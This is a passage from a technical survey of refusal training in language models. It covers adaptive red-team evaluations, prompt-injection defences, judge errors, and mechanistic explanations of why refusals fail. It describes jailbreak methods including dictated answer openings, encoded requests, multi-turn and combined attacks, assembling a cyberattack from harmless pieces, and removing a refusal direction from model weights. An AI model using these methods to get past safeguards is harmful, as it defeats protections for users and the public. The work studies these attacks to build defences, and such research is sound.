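Scoring each answer separately also fails to catch a user who collects the pieces of an attack through harmless requests. In ten sessions, outside testers asked Fable 5.1 for separate parts of a cyberattack without mentioning the target or the aim. Six sessions produced no working attack, but in three of the other four, a weaker model assembled one from generic, defensive or educational material that Fable 5.1 had provided.

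Later research has continued to move away from bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, keeps the boundary between answering and refusing but aims to make refusals more explanatory and constructive.

### Measuring the loss of general ability

Refusal training can also make a model worse at tasks that have nothing to do with safety. The losses are often small on average but uneven. For example, training on the STAR-1 data hardly changed average reasoning scores but made one model noticeably worse at programming.

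In the WildJailbreak experiment, adding all four kinds of safety data lowered the AlpacaEval score from 75.9% to 74.6% and raised the MT-Bench score from 5.84 to 6.29. *WildTeaming at Scale* also tested a model trained on the ordinary examples before the researchers removed the refusals from them. That model scored 72.7% on AlpacaEval, so using it as the baseline would show a gain of 1.9 points instead of a loss of 1.3. The model with WildJailbreak data also had 200,000 more training examples than the model without safety examples, which may explain its better MT-Bench score. A fairer control would train the model without safety examples on 200,000 more ordinary ones.

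Developers should test skills separately, since a gain in conversation can hide a loss in mathematics. They also need enough questions to distinguish a real difference from chance. If two models each answer about 70% of questions correctly, and each takes a separate random sample of 500, chance alone can produce a gap of five or six points. Reliably measuring a two-point gap takes several thousand questions. Giving both models the same questions reduces the number needed, because neither model can then get an easier set.

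Safety training can lower a model's test score without reducing its skill, because the model may refuse questions it could answer. If a model can answer 80% of a test's questions but safety training makes it refuse a random 5% of them, its score falls to 76%. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes a similar difficulty with Claude Fable 5, caused by filters instead of training. The testing company Vals AI published one set of scores that included answers from a less capable substitute model and another that counted every refusal as a failure. For refusal training, a developer can report the refusal rate separately and compare accuracy on the questions that the model answered both before and after the training. If that accuracy hasn't changed, the lower score probably comes from over-refusal, and adding more harmless examples to the safety data is a better remedy than more training in the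 skill.

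## Testing the trained model against attackers who adapt

Most of the attack results so far come from researchers testing their own defence, usually with attacks that others had designed for other models. These tests catch obvious failures, but a real attacker can read the paper, probe the trained model and change tactics when an attack fails. In 2025 and 2026 independent teams tested published defences this way, or at least with a much wider range of attacks. They found that training the weights often gave less protection than the original results suggested.

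### Setting up the test

The tester should first state what access the attacker has. An open-weight developer learns very little from a good result against attackers who see only the model's text.

An evaluation should also state how many queries, how much computing time and how many hours of human work the attackers were allowed. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. They argue that a defence that falls to a cluster of graphics processors running for a day is not secure in the way that encryption is. A company might still care how much computing or work an attack takes, since needing a lot discourages casual misuse. When Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on Llama 3 8B, the attacks used between about 900 and about 444,000 tokens per harmful request.

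The attacker should also know how the defence works. Cryptographers have assumed this since the 1880s, because secrets leak and a defence that depends on one fails completely when it does. Nasr and colleagues' automated attack on MELON, a run-time defence for agents, succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it.

A sound test uses both programs and people as attackers. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why programs are less reliable here than in earlier work on images. An attack on an image classifier aims to produce a wrong label and can change each pixel only up to a fixed limit, so a program can follow the gradient to a near-worst case. Harmful text is not so clearly defined, and an attacker can use almost any prompt. People therefore still find more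 effective attacks than automated methods do, often with tactics that are hard to optimise, such as long conversations. A test that allows only one message per attack misses those tactics.

Using several automated attackers also helps. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li used three leading language models to attack agents in 21 scenarios. Together, the models found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one found alone.

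### Why repetition matters

A jailbreak that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries, since 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63. A patient attacker will therefore probably need only an afternoon to beat a model whose developer reports a 1% attack success rate (ASR) per attempt.

A model may still be vulnerable even if every attack in a test fails. If a tester makes 100 independent attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Ruling out a success rate of 1% at the same confidence level takes about 300 failures in a row.

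Real tries are rarely independent, so the actual success rate can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. If half of the harmful requests never work and the other half work 2% of the time, the average is still 1% per try, but after 100 tries only 43% of the requests will have worked at least once. An attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than predicted. Testers should therefore measure success after, say, 1, 10 and 100 tries instead of calculating the later figures from the first.

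Jain and colleagues ran a similar test. Between 0% and 1% of attacks worked on the attacker's first message. Over 15 rounds, in which the attacker could study earlier replies, between 8.3% and 19.0% worked. The defending model had no memory of earlier rounds, so each round was a fresh try. Fifteen independent tries with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once about 14% of the time, so much of the increase may have come from repetition alone. The experiment also used attacks on agents, where the harmful instructions come from outside content rather than the user.

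### The Attacker Moves Second

Circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's internal states when it starts to produce harmful text, had failed an independent test by 2025. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, note that an attack from the original evaluation needed only three changes to break both released models. R2D2, which was trained against one kind of automated attack, complied with most rephrased requests in the *MixAT* comparison.

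In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions published a much broader test, which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They chose 12 defences, whose originally reported ASRs were mostly near zero, and attacked each with whichever of four approaches seemed most promising. Three approaches were automated and used gradient methods, reinforcement learning or a search guided by a language model. The fourth was a public competition for human attackers. The attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences.

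Three of the 12 defences changed the model's weights, and of these only circuit breakers were meant to stop jailbreaks. The other two, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, address prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to turn the model against its user by hiding instructions in material it reads, such as an email or a web page. The model has to ignore those instructions even if the same request would be harmless coming from the user. This differs from refusing harmful requests, so the results for StruQ and MetaSecAlign are only indirect evidence about refusal training.

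The reinforcement-learning attack reached an attack success rate of 100% against circuit breakers on HarmBench. The attacking model had the methods section of the original paper and could make up to 160 tries at each request, in 32 sessions of five. It trained on the results, so later sessions benefited from earlier ones. The same approach beat StruQ in every case the team tried.

The developers of MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, had reported an attack success rate of 2% on the static attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The search attack raised this to 96%. The paper's appendix gives results for other models on the same tasks, including a rerun of the static attack. Each search could make up to 800 queries, and the last column counts only the searches that succeeded.

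| Model | ASR, static attack | ASR, adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

MetaSecAlign's training seems to have cut the static attack's success rate by six-sevenths. It barely lowered the search's success rate, though the attacker needed more than twice as many queries. GPT-5 Mini resisted the search better without any added defence, but three-quarters of the searches still succeeded, which its perfect score on the static attack did not predict. Nasr and colleagues expect that an attacker with a larger budget would break it as well.

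They compare these failures with early work on image classifiers, where training on precomputed attacks also failed. The comparison fits circuit breakers less well, because their training data contained no jailbreaks. They didn't test R2D2, continuous adversarial training or latent adversarial training, which all search for new attacks during training, so the results can't show that every kind of adversarial training would fail as badly.

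These results weaken the general claim that defences in the weights generalise better. The prompt-level defences did about as badly as the trained ones. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against one that adds an optimised safety prompt, and more than 95% of the time against two that mark or repeat the user's instructions. Against the filters, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the search's lowest success rate was 71%. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these numbers, because they tested different defences on different benchmarks. But if training the weights gave fundamentally stronger protection, it should have been visible in these results.

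#### People against programs

More than 500 people entered the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes. It covered only prompt injection, so no human attacker in this study tried to break circuit breakers. The researchers could compare the entrants with the automated search on 29 scenarios.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All human entrants together | 100% |
| Best single entrant who tried all 29 | 75% |
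| Automated search, up to 800 queries | 69% |

The comparison between the top and bottom rows favours the humans, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and only one had to succeed, whereas the search had a single run. Its results varied a great deal between runs, so a few restarts would probably have helped. The search also beat the other two people who tried all 29 scenarios. However, the humans collectively needed fewer queries than the search did.

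The competition's raw success rates can make a defence look stronger than it is. In one challenge, only 0.4% of submissions against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with the MELON defence on, compared with 11.1% with it off. But entrants ranged from experts to people submitting almost at random, and 500 independent tries at 0.4% would still produce at least one success about 87% of the time. For a harm that needs to happen only once, whether any attempt succeeded matters more than the average success rate.

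Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give their human testers full details of the defences, and that academics spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand before publishing it. They also want researchers to release defences in a form that other people can easily attack. Even if testers try hard to break a model and fail, this does not prove that the model is robust.

### Thirteen attacks and five defences

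Xu and colleagues presented a broader systematisation at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026, but it gives each attacker less freedom. They ran 13 published attacks on ten models, then tested five defences on two of those models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The harmful requests came from HarmBench. Each attack kept the settings from its paper, with conversations limited to 20 turns. Some attacks react to the model's replies, but nobody redesigned them to beat a particular defence.

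To measure a defence, they use the defence success rate (DSR), the proportion of previously successful attacks that the defence removes:

DSR = (ASR without defence − ASR with defence) / ASR without defence

One automated attack, confusingly named LLM-Adaptive, had an ASR of 97% against Llama 3 8B. With circuit breakers the ASR fell to about 10%, so

DSR = (97 − 10) / 97 = 0.897

or 89.7%. Against ActorBreaker, an attack that unfolds over several turns of conversation, the same defence on the same model had a DSR of only 24%. Zou and colleagues had limited their claims for circuit breakers to single-turn conversations, and this result suggests they were right to.

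DSR should be reported with the original ASR. A fall in ASR from 80% to 40% and a fall from 2% to 1% both give a DSR of 50%, although 40% of attacks on the first model still succeed. DSR also doesn't measure over-refusal. Readers can't safely combine a DSR with a baseline from elsewhere in the paper, because the baselines don't always match. One attack on Mistral 7B has an ASR of 23% in one table and 46% in another.

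#### Trained weights against a reminder in the prompt

The study tested all five defences against the same attacks, so it comes close to the comparison needed to test the claim about generalisation. Of the five, only circuit breakers change the protected model's weights. The table gives the average DSR across all 13 attacks, weighted equally, and the DSR against the multi-turn attack.

| Defence | Mistral 7B, average | Llama 3 8B, average | Mistral 7B, multi-turn | Llama 3 8B, multi-turn |
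|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 71% | 77% | 63% | 24% |
| Safety reminder in the system prompt | 31% | 91% | 15% | 62% |
| Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier | 69% | 58% | 21% | 52% |
| Hidden State Guard, which reads internal states | 88% | 92% | 32% | 46% |
| Aligner, which rewrites answers | 45% | 39% | 65% | 2% |

On Mistral 7B, circuit breakers beat the safety reminder against all 13 attacks. On Llama 3 8B, the reminder did better against 11 of them and tied on another. Xu and colleagues think the reminder works better on models that already have more safety training, and Mistral had less than Llama. If so, a few sentences in the prompt can make existing refusal training much more effective but can't replace it.

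The claim that changing the weights generalises better held on only one of the two models. Hidden State Guard had the best average on both without changing the model, which fits the earlier finding that a classifier reading the model's internal states did nearly as well as circuit breakers. However, none of the attackers had set out to fool Hidden State Guard or the reminder, and Nasr and colleagues' results give little reason to think that either would keep its lead against someone who had.

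The multi-turn attack was hard for nearly everything in the table to resist, and no defence worked well against it on both models. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because safety training mostly uses short exchanges. The attack had a success rate of 53% against OpenAI's o1-mini and 35.5% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two older models that were among the most robust in the study.

### How the two studies can both be right

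Nasr and colleagues broke circuit breakers on every request, while Xu and colleagues found that circuit breakers stopped most attacks. The results are compatible because the two studies tested different attackers.

In the first study, the attacker had read about the defence and trained against it. The second study used attacks from papers about other targets and kept their original settings. One of these, LLM-Adaptive, is powerful and resource-intensive, but it was not designed to break circuit breakers. Its 10% success rate estimates how often a reused attack gets through, while the 100% in the first study shows what someone can achieve with an attack built for this defence.

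Repetition alone could explain much of the gap, even if the attacker learned nothing from earlier tries. If a single try worked 3% of the time, at least one of 160 independent tries would succeed on more than 99% of requests. The two teams also used different judges. Nasr and colleagues used HarmBench's classifier as part of their attacker's score and then checked the successes by hand, while Xu and colleagues relied mainly on GPT-4o.

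A developer can use both figures. The fixed attacks show whether training has made the model harder to break with methods already in circulation, which matters because most people who want a jailbreak will copy one. The adaptive result indicates how long that benefit might last once a skilled attacker tries to break the model. It deserves more weight for the most serious harms, because once a single expert publishes a working jailbreak, others can copy it.

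### When the judge is wrong

All these percentages depend on a judge, normally another language model. Rando and colleagues describe three ways such a judge can mislead. It may be less accurate than a person, for example by counting every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. The text that fools the model may also fool the judge. And a defence may resemble the judge so closely that the two make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, a defence that ran the judge on every answer and blocked whatever it flagged would get a perfect score, however many harmful answers the judge missed.

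The last problem is that Llama Guard was both one of the defences in Xu and colleagues' study and the second judge, used to check GPT-4o. People settled the cases where the two judges disagreed, which reduces the risk, but an answer that both misjudged would have gone unnoticed. Pathmanathan and Huang ran a similar risk by using the same classifier for training and testing.

Small faults in a judge can produce large false findings. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, first used a judge that looked for stock refusal phrases. It gave Llama 3 8B an ASR of 16.8% and its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, an ASR of 40.8%, which made the newer model look much more vulnerable. A second judge, a language model that assessed the content of the answers, gave 17.2% and 18.4%. Part of the error arose because the first judge recognised only straight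 apostrophes, so it counted at least 80 refusals with curly ones as successful attacks, 49 of them from Llama 3.1. Niloy and Rahaman haven't yet checked the second judge against human labels, so its figures are provisional.

The prompt shown to the judge can affect the results more than the choice of judge. In *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) saved a set of answers from one attack and had HarmBench's classifier mark them twice. When the classifier saw the original harmful request alongside each answer, it called between 3% and 18% of the answers harmful, depending on which model had helped to write the attacks. When it saw the attacker's rewritten prompt instead, it called 83% to 94% of the same answers harmful. The original request is the right comparison, so a researcher who supplies the rewritten prompt by mistake could report that an attack is highly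 effective when it rarely works.

A judge's false positives accumulate when an attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, which is a low rate. If an attacker makes 160 attempts at each request and the judge's errors are independent, the judge will flag at least one answer for about 80% of the requests, even if the model never gives any harmful help. An attacker who optimises against the judge's score will find such errors faster. Nasr and colleagues let their attacker choose what text it would try to make StruQ's model write, and it learned to earn high scores by exploiting a general habit of language models unrelated to the defence. They checked their successful attacks by hand because of this risk.

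A better automated judge reduces the need for checking by hand but doesn't remove it. Xu and colleagues compared several automated judges with human labels on 300 examples. A panel of language models that discussed each case came within 0.34 percentage points of the attack success rate based on the human labels, while a single model giving a yes-or-no verdict was off by 11.66 points. Llama Guard was off by 8.33 points but used about one-eighteenth as many tokens as the panel. A judge can get the overall rate nearly right and still mislabel individual examples, because false alarms and missed successes cancel out.

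The practical remedy is to have people read every apparent success, if there are few enough, and a random sample of apparent failures. Checking only the successes would catch false alarms but not the successful attacks that the judge missed. The readers have to know the subject. Rando and colleagues point out that a non-expert can't easily tell whether bomb-making instructions would work, and a model that gives a confident but useless answer has failed very differently from one that gives an accurate answer.

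### Scores that don't compare

Even with a perfect judge, an ASR applies only to a particular combination of model, attack, defence, requests and settings. In a study of 20 attacks on 11 models, Hong and colleagues took one attack that uses a second language model as a helper and changed only the helper. The attack's ASR against the same target ranged from 27% to 61%. Two papers could therefore report ASRs this far apart for an attack with the same name on the same model without either making an error.

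A model can also have a low ASR because it doesn't understand the attacks. Ministral 8B, a small model from Mistral, answered 55.2% of the harmful requests when researchers asked plainly. Under 16 kinds of attack, the average fell to 24.8% because the model often failed to understand the disguised requests. Testers should therefore report the rate for plain requests next to the rate under attack, and check whether the model can handle harmless requests in the same disguises.

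Averages over attacks hide the weakness an attacker would use. In the same study, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, since superseded, had an average ASR of 4.7%, but one attack reached 41.8%. Xu and colleagues found an average of 23.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 79.5% for the single attack that worked best on it. An attacker who can try every attack will use the one that works best, so the highest ASR, or the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeds, describes the risk better than the mean does. The mean also falls when weak attacks are added to a benchmark, even though the model is no safer.

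Public benchmarks also become less reliable over time, because developers may train on them, deliberately or not. To see how much this could distort the results, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two older models on HarmBench itself. The models' average ASR fell by 27.9 percentage points on HarmBench and by 26.1 points on a new set of requests chosen to have little overlap with it. This suggests that refusal training carries over to new requests, but the test doesn't show whether it carries over to new kinds of attack, because those stayed the same. The fine-tuned models also remained easier to jailbreak than o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so exposure to the benchmark probably doesn't explain all of the newer models' advantage.

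Rando and colleagues note that companies update hosted models without announcement, sometimes to block an attack that researchers have just published. A later team that fails to reproduce the attack can't tell whether the original result was wrong, the model has improved, or the company has added a filter around it. A developer judging its own refusal training gets the clearest evidence by testing the model before and after training with the same filters, requests, attack budget and judge, and letting the attacker start from scratch against each version.

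## Finding out why trained refusals fail

A successful attack rarely shows why the refusal failed, and the right repair depends on the cause. A model that was never trained on a particular way of disguising harmful requests may need more varied examples, while one that can't stop a harmful answer once it has begun needs training in how to stop. Researchers have proposed several explanations since 2023. These overlap, so one failure can have more than one cause.

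### Helpfulness competes with safety

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in training. They called the first competing objectives. A chat model learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes refusing conflict with the other two. One kind of attack tells the model how to begin its answer. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it, and a refusal is then very unlikely to come next.

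An instruction about the form of the answer can change whether the model refuses. Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. When the prompt dictated an eager opening, 22% of the requests succeeded, compared with 6% when it dictated a neutral greeting. When the prompt banned the usual phrases of a refusal, 25% succeeded, and when those rules were reversed, none did. The first difference (seven requests against two) could be chance, but the second (eight against none) probably isn't.

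Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve the problem, because the conflict is in the training objective. The KL penalty in RLHF, for example, holds the model close to an earlier version that refused less. They suggested teaching human values from pretraining onwards, and *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) proposes one such method, with regular reflection on safety during pretraining. Anthropic's experiment with documents about its constitution is some evidence that early training can help, although it measured blackmail by agents, not refusals. OpenAI's safe completions reduce the conflict by rewarding partial answers that are both safe and useful.

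### Requests unlike the safety examples

The second weakness is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues showed this with a standard text encoding, which GPT-4 had probably learned from web pages. Encoding both the request and the answer raised the success rate of harmful requests from 3% to 34% on GPT-4 and from 0% to 38% on Claude v1.3. Only 3% succeeded on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, because it usually couldn't read the encoded request.

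A developer can look for this gap by testing harmless requests in the same disguise. If the model answers both the harmless and the harmful requests, it can understand the disguise but hasn't learned to refuse harmful requests written that way.

Adding the missing kind of example to the training data often stops that kind of attack, but others can still work. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. One popular role-play prompt that succeeded on 75% of requests to GPT-4 never worked on Claude, although Claude also refused a harmless request in the same format. But for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the 28 attacks still worked on Claude. In the *MixAT* comparison, training on rephrased requests similarly gave little protection against optimised suffixes.

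Attackers can also combine techniques. Against Claude v1.3, three techniques succeeded on 0%, 16% and 38% of requests when used separately, and on 66% when used together. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) concludes from tests with combined attacks that safety training generalises less widely than a model's abilities. Adding training examples can't cover every combination, since even 20 techniques make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

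Trained refusals can fail even when a harmful request is not disguised. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used questions about hazardous knowledge to study two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The internal signal associated with refusal was weaker when the models had to choose a lettered answer than when the question was open-ended. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests a more systematic way to find such failures, by relating each one to the kinds of language that different stages of training covered.

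Long prompts cause a different problem, because accumulated text can gradually change a model's behaviour. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 2 13B Chat increasing amounts of text written by a copy fine-tuned to be disagreeable. After about three sentences, the chat model's answers became disagreeable too. Adding the default system prompt delayed the change by only about one sentence. The experiment tested a personality trait rather than refusals, but it shows how a safeguard can delay a failure without preventing it.

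### Safety training mostly changes the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, proposed that safety training mainly teaches a model to start with a refusal. Llama 2 7B Chat opened its answers to 96.1% of harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answers with a phrase of this kind, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues.

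To measure how deep the training goes, they took 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and compared the safety-trained model with its base model at each token of the answer:

D_k = KL(π_aligned(· | x, y_1 … y_(k−1)) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_1 … y_(k−1)))

Here x is the request, and both models are given the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer y. Suppose only two next tokens are possible, one that starts a refusal and one that starts to comply. If the trained model gives the refusal token a probability of 0.99 and the base model gives it 0.10, D_k is about 2.2. If the two models give identical probabilities at a later token, D_k is zero there. In the Llama and Gemma models that Qi and colleagues tested, D_k was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

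If refusal training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response, a model may refuse a plain request but continue a harmful answer when someone else writes its opening. This may also explain why many suffix attacks work, since they optimise the prompt to make the model begin with a compliant phrase. Fine-tuning attacks provide some support for this explanation too. Training Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples changed the first few tokens most and raised its attack success rate (ASR) to 88.9%. When Qi and colleagues limited how much training could change those tokens, the ASR reached only 4.6%.

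Like supervised fine-tuning, RLHF gives a model little practice in stopping partway through a harmful answer. A model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it is not penalised for what would follow. Two later papers describe this in terms of gradients. According to *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), the training signal concentrates on early tokens and weakens later in the answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this result, under its own assumptions, for both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO). A base model's ability to continue a sufficiently long harmful opening can survive the training unchanged.

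#### Training on recovery

Qi and colleagues' repair was to train on recovery from a harmful start. Each of 256 safety examples had a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The loss was

L = α × average of [−log π_θ(r | x, h_1 … h_k)] + (1 − α) × average of [−log π_θ(y′ | x′)]

where x′ and y′ are ordinary prompts and the original model's answers to them, and α was 0.2. Half the time k was zero, which makes an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise the program picked k at random between 1 and 100, so the model learned to refuse after that many harmful tokens. The table gives ASRs for Llama 2 7B Chat.

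| Attack | Before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker supplies the first 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Attacker supplies the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, second set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, first set of requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The fix worked best against the problem it was designed for and only halved GCG's success rate on the first set. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the training.

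*SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used the same method and settings on Llama 3 8B Instruct, as one part of a larger defence. The newer model was initially just as vulnerable, and supplying the first 10 tokens succeeded 81.5% of the time. Recovery training alone reduced this to 0.6%. It also reduced the success rates of five other published attacks from between 7.0% and 23.0% to between 0% and 6.6%. The effect therefore holds beyond Llama 2, at least against standard attacks.

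#### Decoupled refusal training

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, reached a similar diagnosis independently. In two Llama 3 chat models, 99.5% of refusals contained the usual words of refusal within the first five tokens. Their method, decoupled refusal training (DeRTa), also puts part of a harmful answer before a refusal. But that gives the model only one change of course to learn from in each example, so they added a second term:

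L = − average of [log P(r | q, first k tokens of h)] − average of [Σ_t log P("sorry" | q, h_1 … h_(t−1))]

Here q is the request, and r and h are again the refusal and the harmful answer. The second term trains the model to predict "sorry" at every position in the harmful answer, so a 200-token answer trains it to stop at 200 different points.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 70B, which had no earlier instruction tuning, on 60,000 helpful examples and data from 3,000 harmful requests. The black-box column averages four attacks, and the white-box column averages two. CodeAttack, one of the black-box attacks, presents a request as a programming task.

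| Safety training | CodeAttack | Black-box average | White-box average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 86.0% | 63.6% | 84.5% |
| Harmful openings only | 88.0% | 55.8% | 30.5% |
| "Sorry" at every position only | 28.0% | 17.6% | 8.5% |
| Both | 21.5% | 11.8% | 3.0% |

Training on harmful openings alone hardly helped against the black-box attacks, so most of the improvement came from the second term. DPO on the same pairs of safe and harmful answers didn't improve resistance to CodeAttack either, which suggests that the model benefited from practising stopping partway through a harmful answer and not just from seeing harmful text. The average score for mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions fell only from 81.9 to 81.4. But none of those tests measures over-refusal, and a model trained to interrupt itself could easily interrupt harmless answers.

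When a model stops late, the user also sees some harmful text, which may already include the important detail. On one set of jailbreaks, the new model blocked 79 of the 82 requests that had defeated ordinary training, but in 41 of them it began a harmful answer before it stopped.

#### Deeper changes, or a better decision at the start

More recent work also trains the later tokens of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents preference data in stages and compares this method with standard DPO on three models. Over tokens 20 to 100, staged training suppressed unsafe tokens on average 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO, and the models better resisted attacks that supply the opening of an answer.

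*ShallowDefend* (2026) takes the opposite approach and lets the first tokens decide the outcome. It trains the model to write an assessment of the request and a decision before answering, so that the defence no longer depends entirely on a stock phrase. The changes from training spread across the assessment, peak near the decision and then fade. An attacker who can supply the opening of an answer might try to supply a false assessment, so the method needs testing against that attack.

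A model that keeps writing a harmful answer may still have detected the harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn at various points in a harmful answer. The model's internal states at those tokens distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, more clearly as the answers grew longer. The states at ordinary words carried a much weaker signal. The model therefore had information about the harm that it wasn't using to choose the next word.

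### A single direction for refusal

A model's internal activations at any point are a long list of numbers, which mathematicians treat as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal depended largely on one direction in this space. They averaged a model's activations h(x) over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

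r = mean of h(x) over harmful x − mean of h(x) over harmless x

They calculated r at several places in the network and kept the version that controlled refusal best. In 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing the activations' component along r largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding r made them refuse harmless ones, including a question about the health benefits of yoga. Someone who has the weights can make the removal permanent with a small edit to them.

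Developers can also use the direction to diagnose a jailbreak. The cosine similarity between h(x) and r measures how strongly a prompt produces the refusal signal. In Qwen 1.8B Chat, the signal stayed high when Arditi and colleagues added random text to harmful requests, but an optimised suffix reduced it to about the level of a harmless request. The attention heads that contributed most to the signal had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This analysis covered only one model and one suffix, so other jailbreaks may work differently.

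Even in the original results, the direction didn't always account for all of a model's refusals. After Arditi and colleagues removed it from Llama 2 7B Chat, 79.9% of harmful requests succeeded without a system prompt, but only 22.6% succeeded with the default one. The safety instructions in that prompt could apparently still produce refusals without the direction. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B.

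Later research has found more structure behind refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, recounts that in 2025 Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of directions that could each control refusal. The same year, Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal direction while the harmfulness direction still marked the request as harmful. Training the model to detect harm better would do little to fix such a failure, because the model already detects the harm but doesn't go on to refuse.

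Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and related behaviour, from declining to help with crime to asking for missing information. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them raised refusals of both harmful and harmless requests to much the same effect, and the choice of direction mainly changed how the model phrased its refusals. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. Simply strengthening a refusal direction is therefore a poor repair, because it also makes the model refuse more harmless requests.

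In at least one newer model, no single direction seems to control refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) looked for one in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Removing a direction measured at the end of the prompt changed only 4% of refusals on new requests, and removing one measured at the last token of the chain of thought changed none. Removing a third, averaged over the chain of thought, eliminated 88% of refusals but made the text incoherent. The difference from Arditi and colleagues' models may come from the reasoning, the safety training or something else. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, sensibly warns against applying findings about particular refusal components to untested models.

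When refusal depends on a few components, a developer can try to spread it across more of them. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did this by switching off neurons during training, and their models also became more truthful. Conversely, Arditi and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction consistently lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The two results suggest that refusing a harmful request and declining to repeat a falsehood partly share a mechanism, although TruthfulQA also includes questions on sensitive subjects that models tend to refuse.

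### Rare behaviours and the prompts that revive them

All these repairs make harmful answers less likely without making them impossible. Wolf and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will then bring the behaviour back. They treat the model's output as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is badly behaved, P₊ is well behaved, and α is the weight of the bad source before anyone writes a prompt. A prompt that looks much more like P₋ than P₊ raises the weight of the bad source, much as evidence changes a probability. The theorem guarantees a successful prompt with a length, in sentences, of

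(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

where β measures how much each sentence distinguishes the two sources, and ε is how close the model's average behaviour must come to the worst level that the bad source guarantees. In experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With values of 20 and 10, and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 2.4 sentences. Making the bad source a thousand times rarer adds only 0.7 of a sentence, because the length depends on the logarithm of α.

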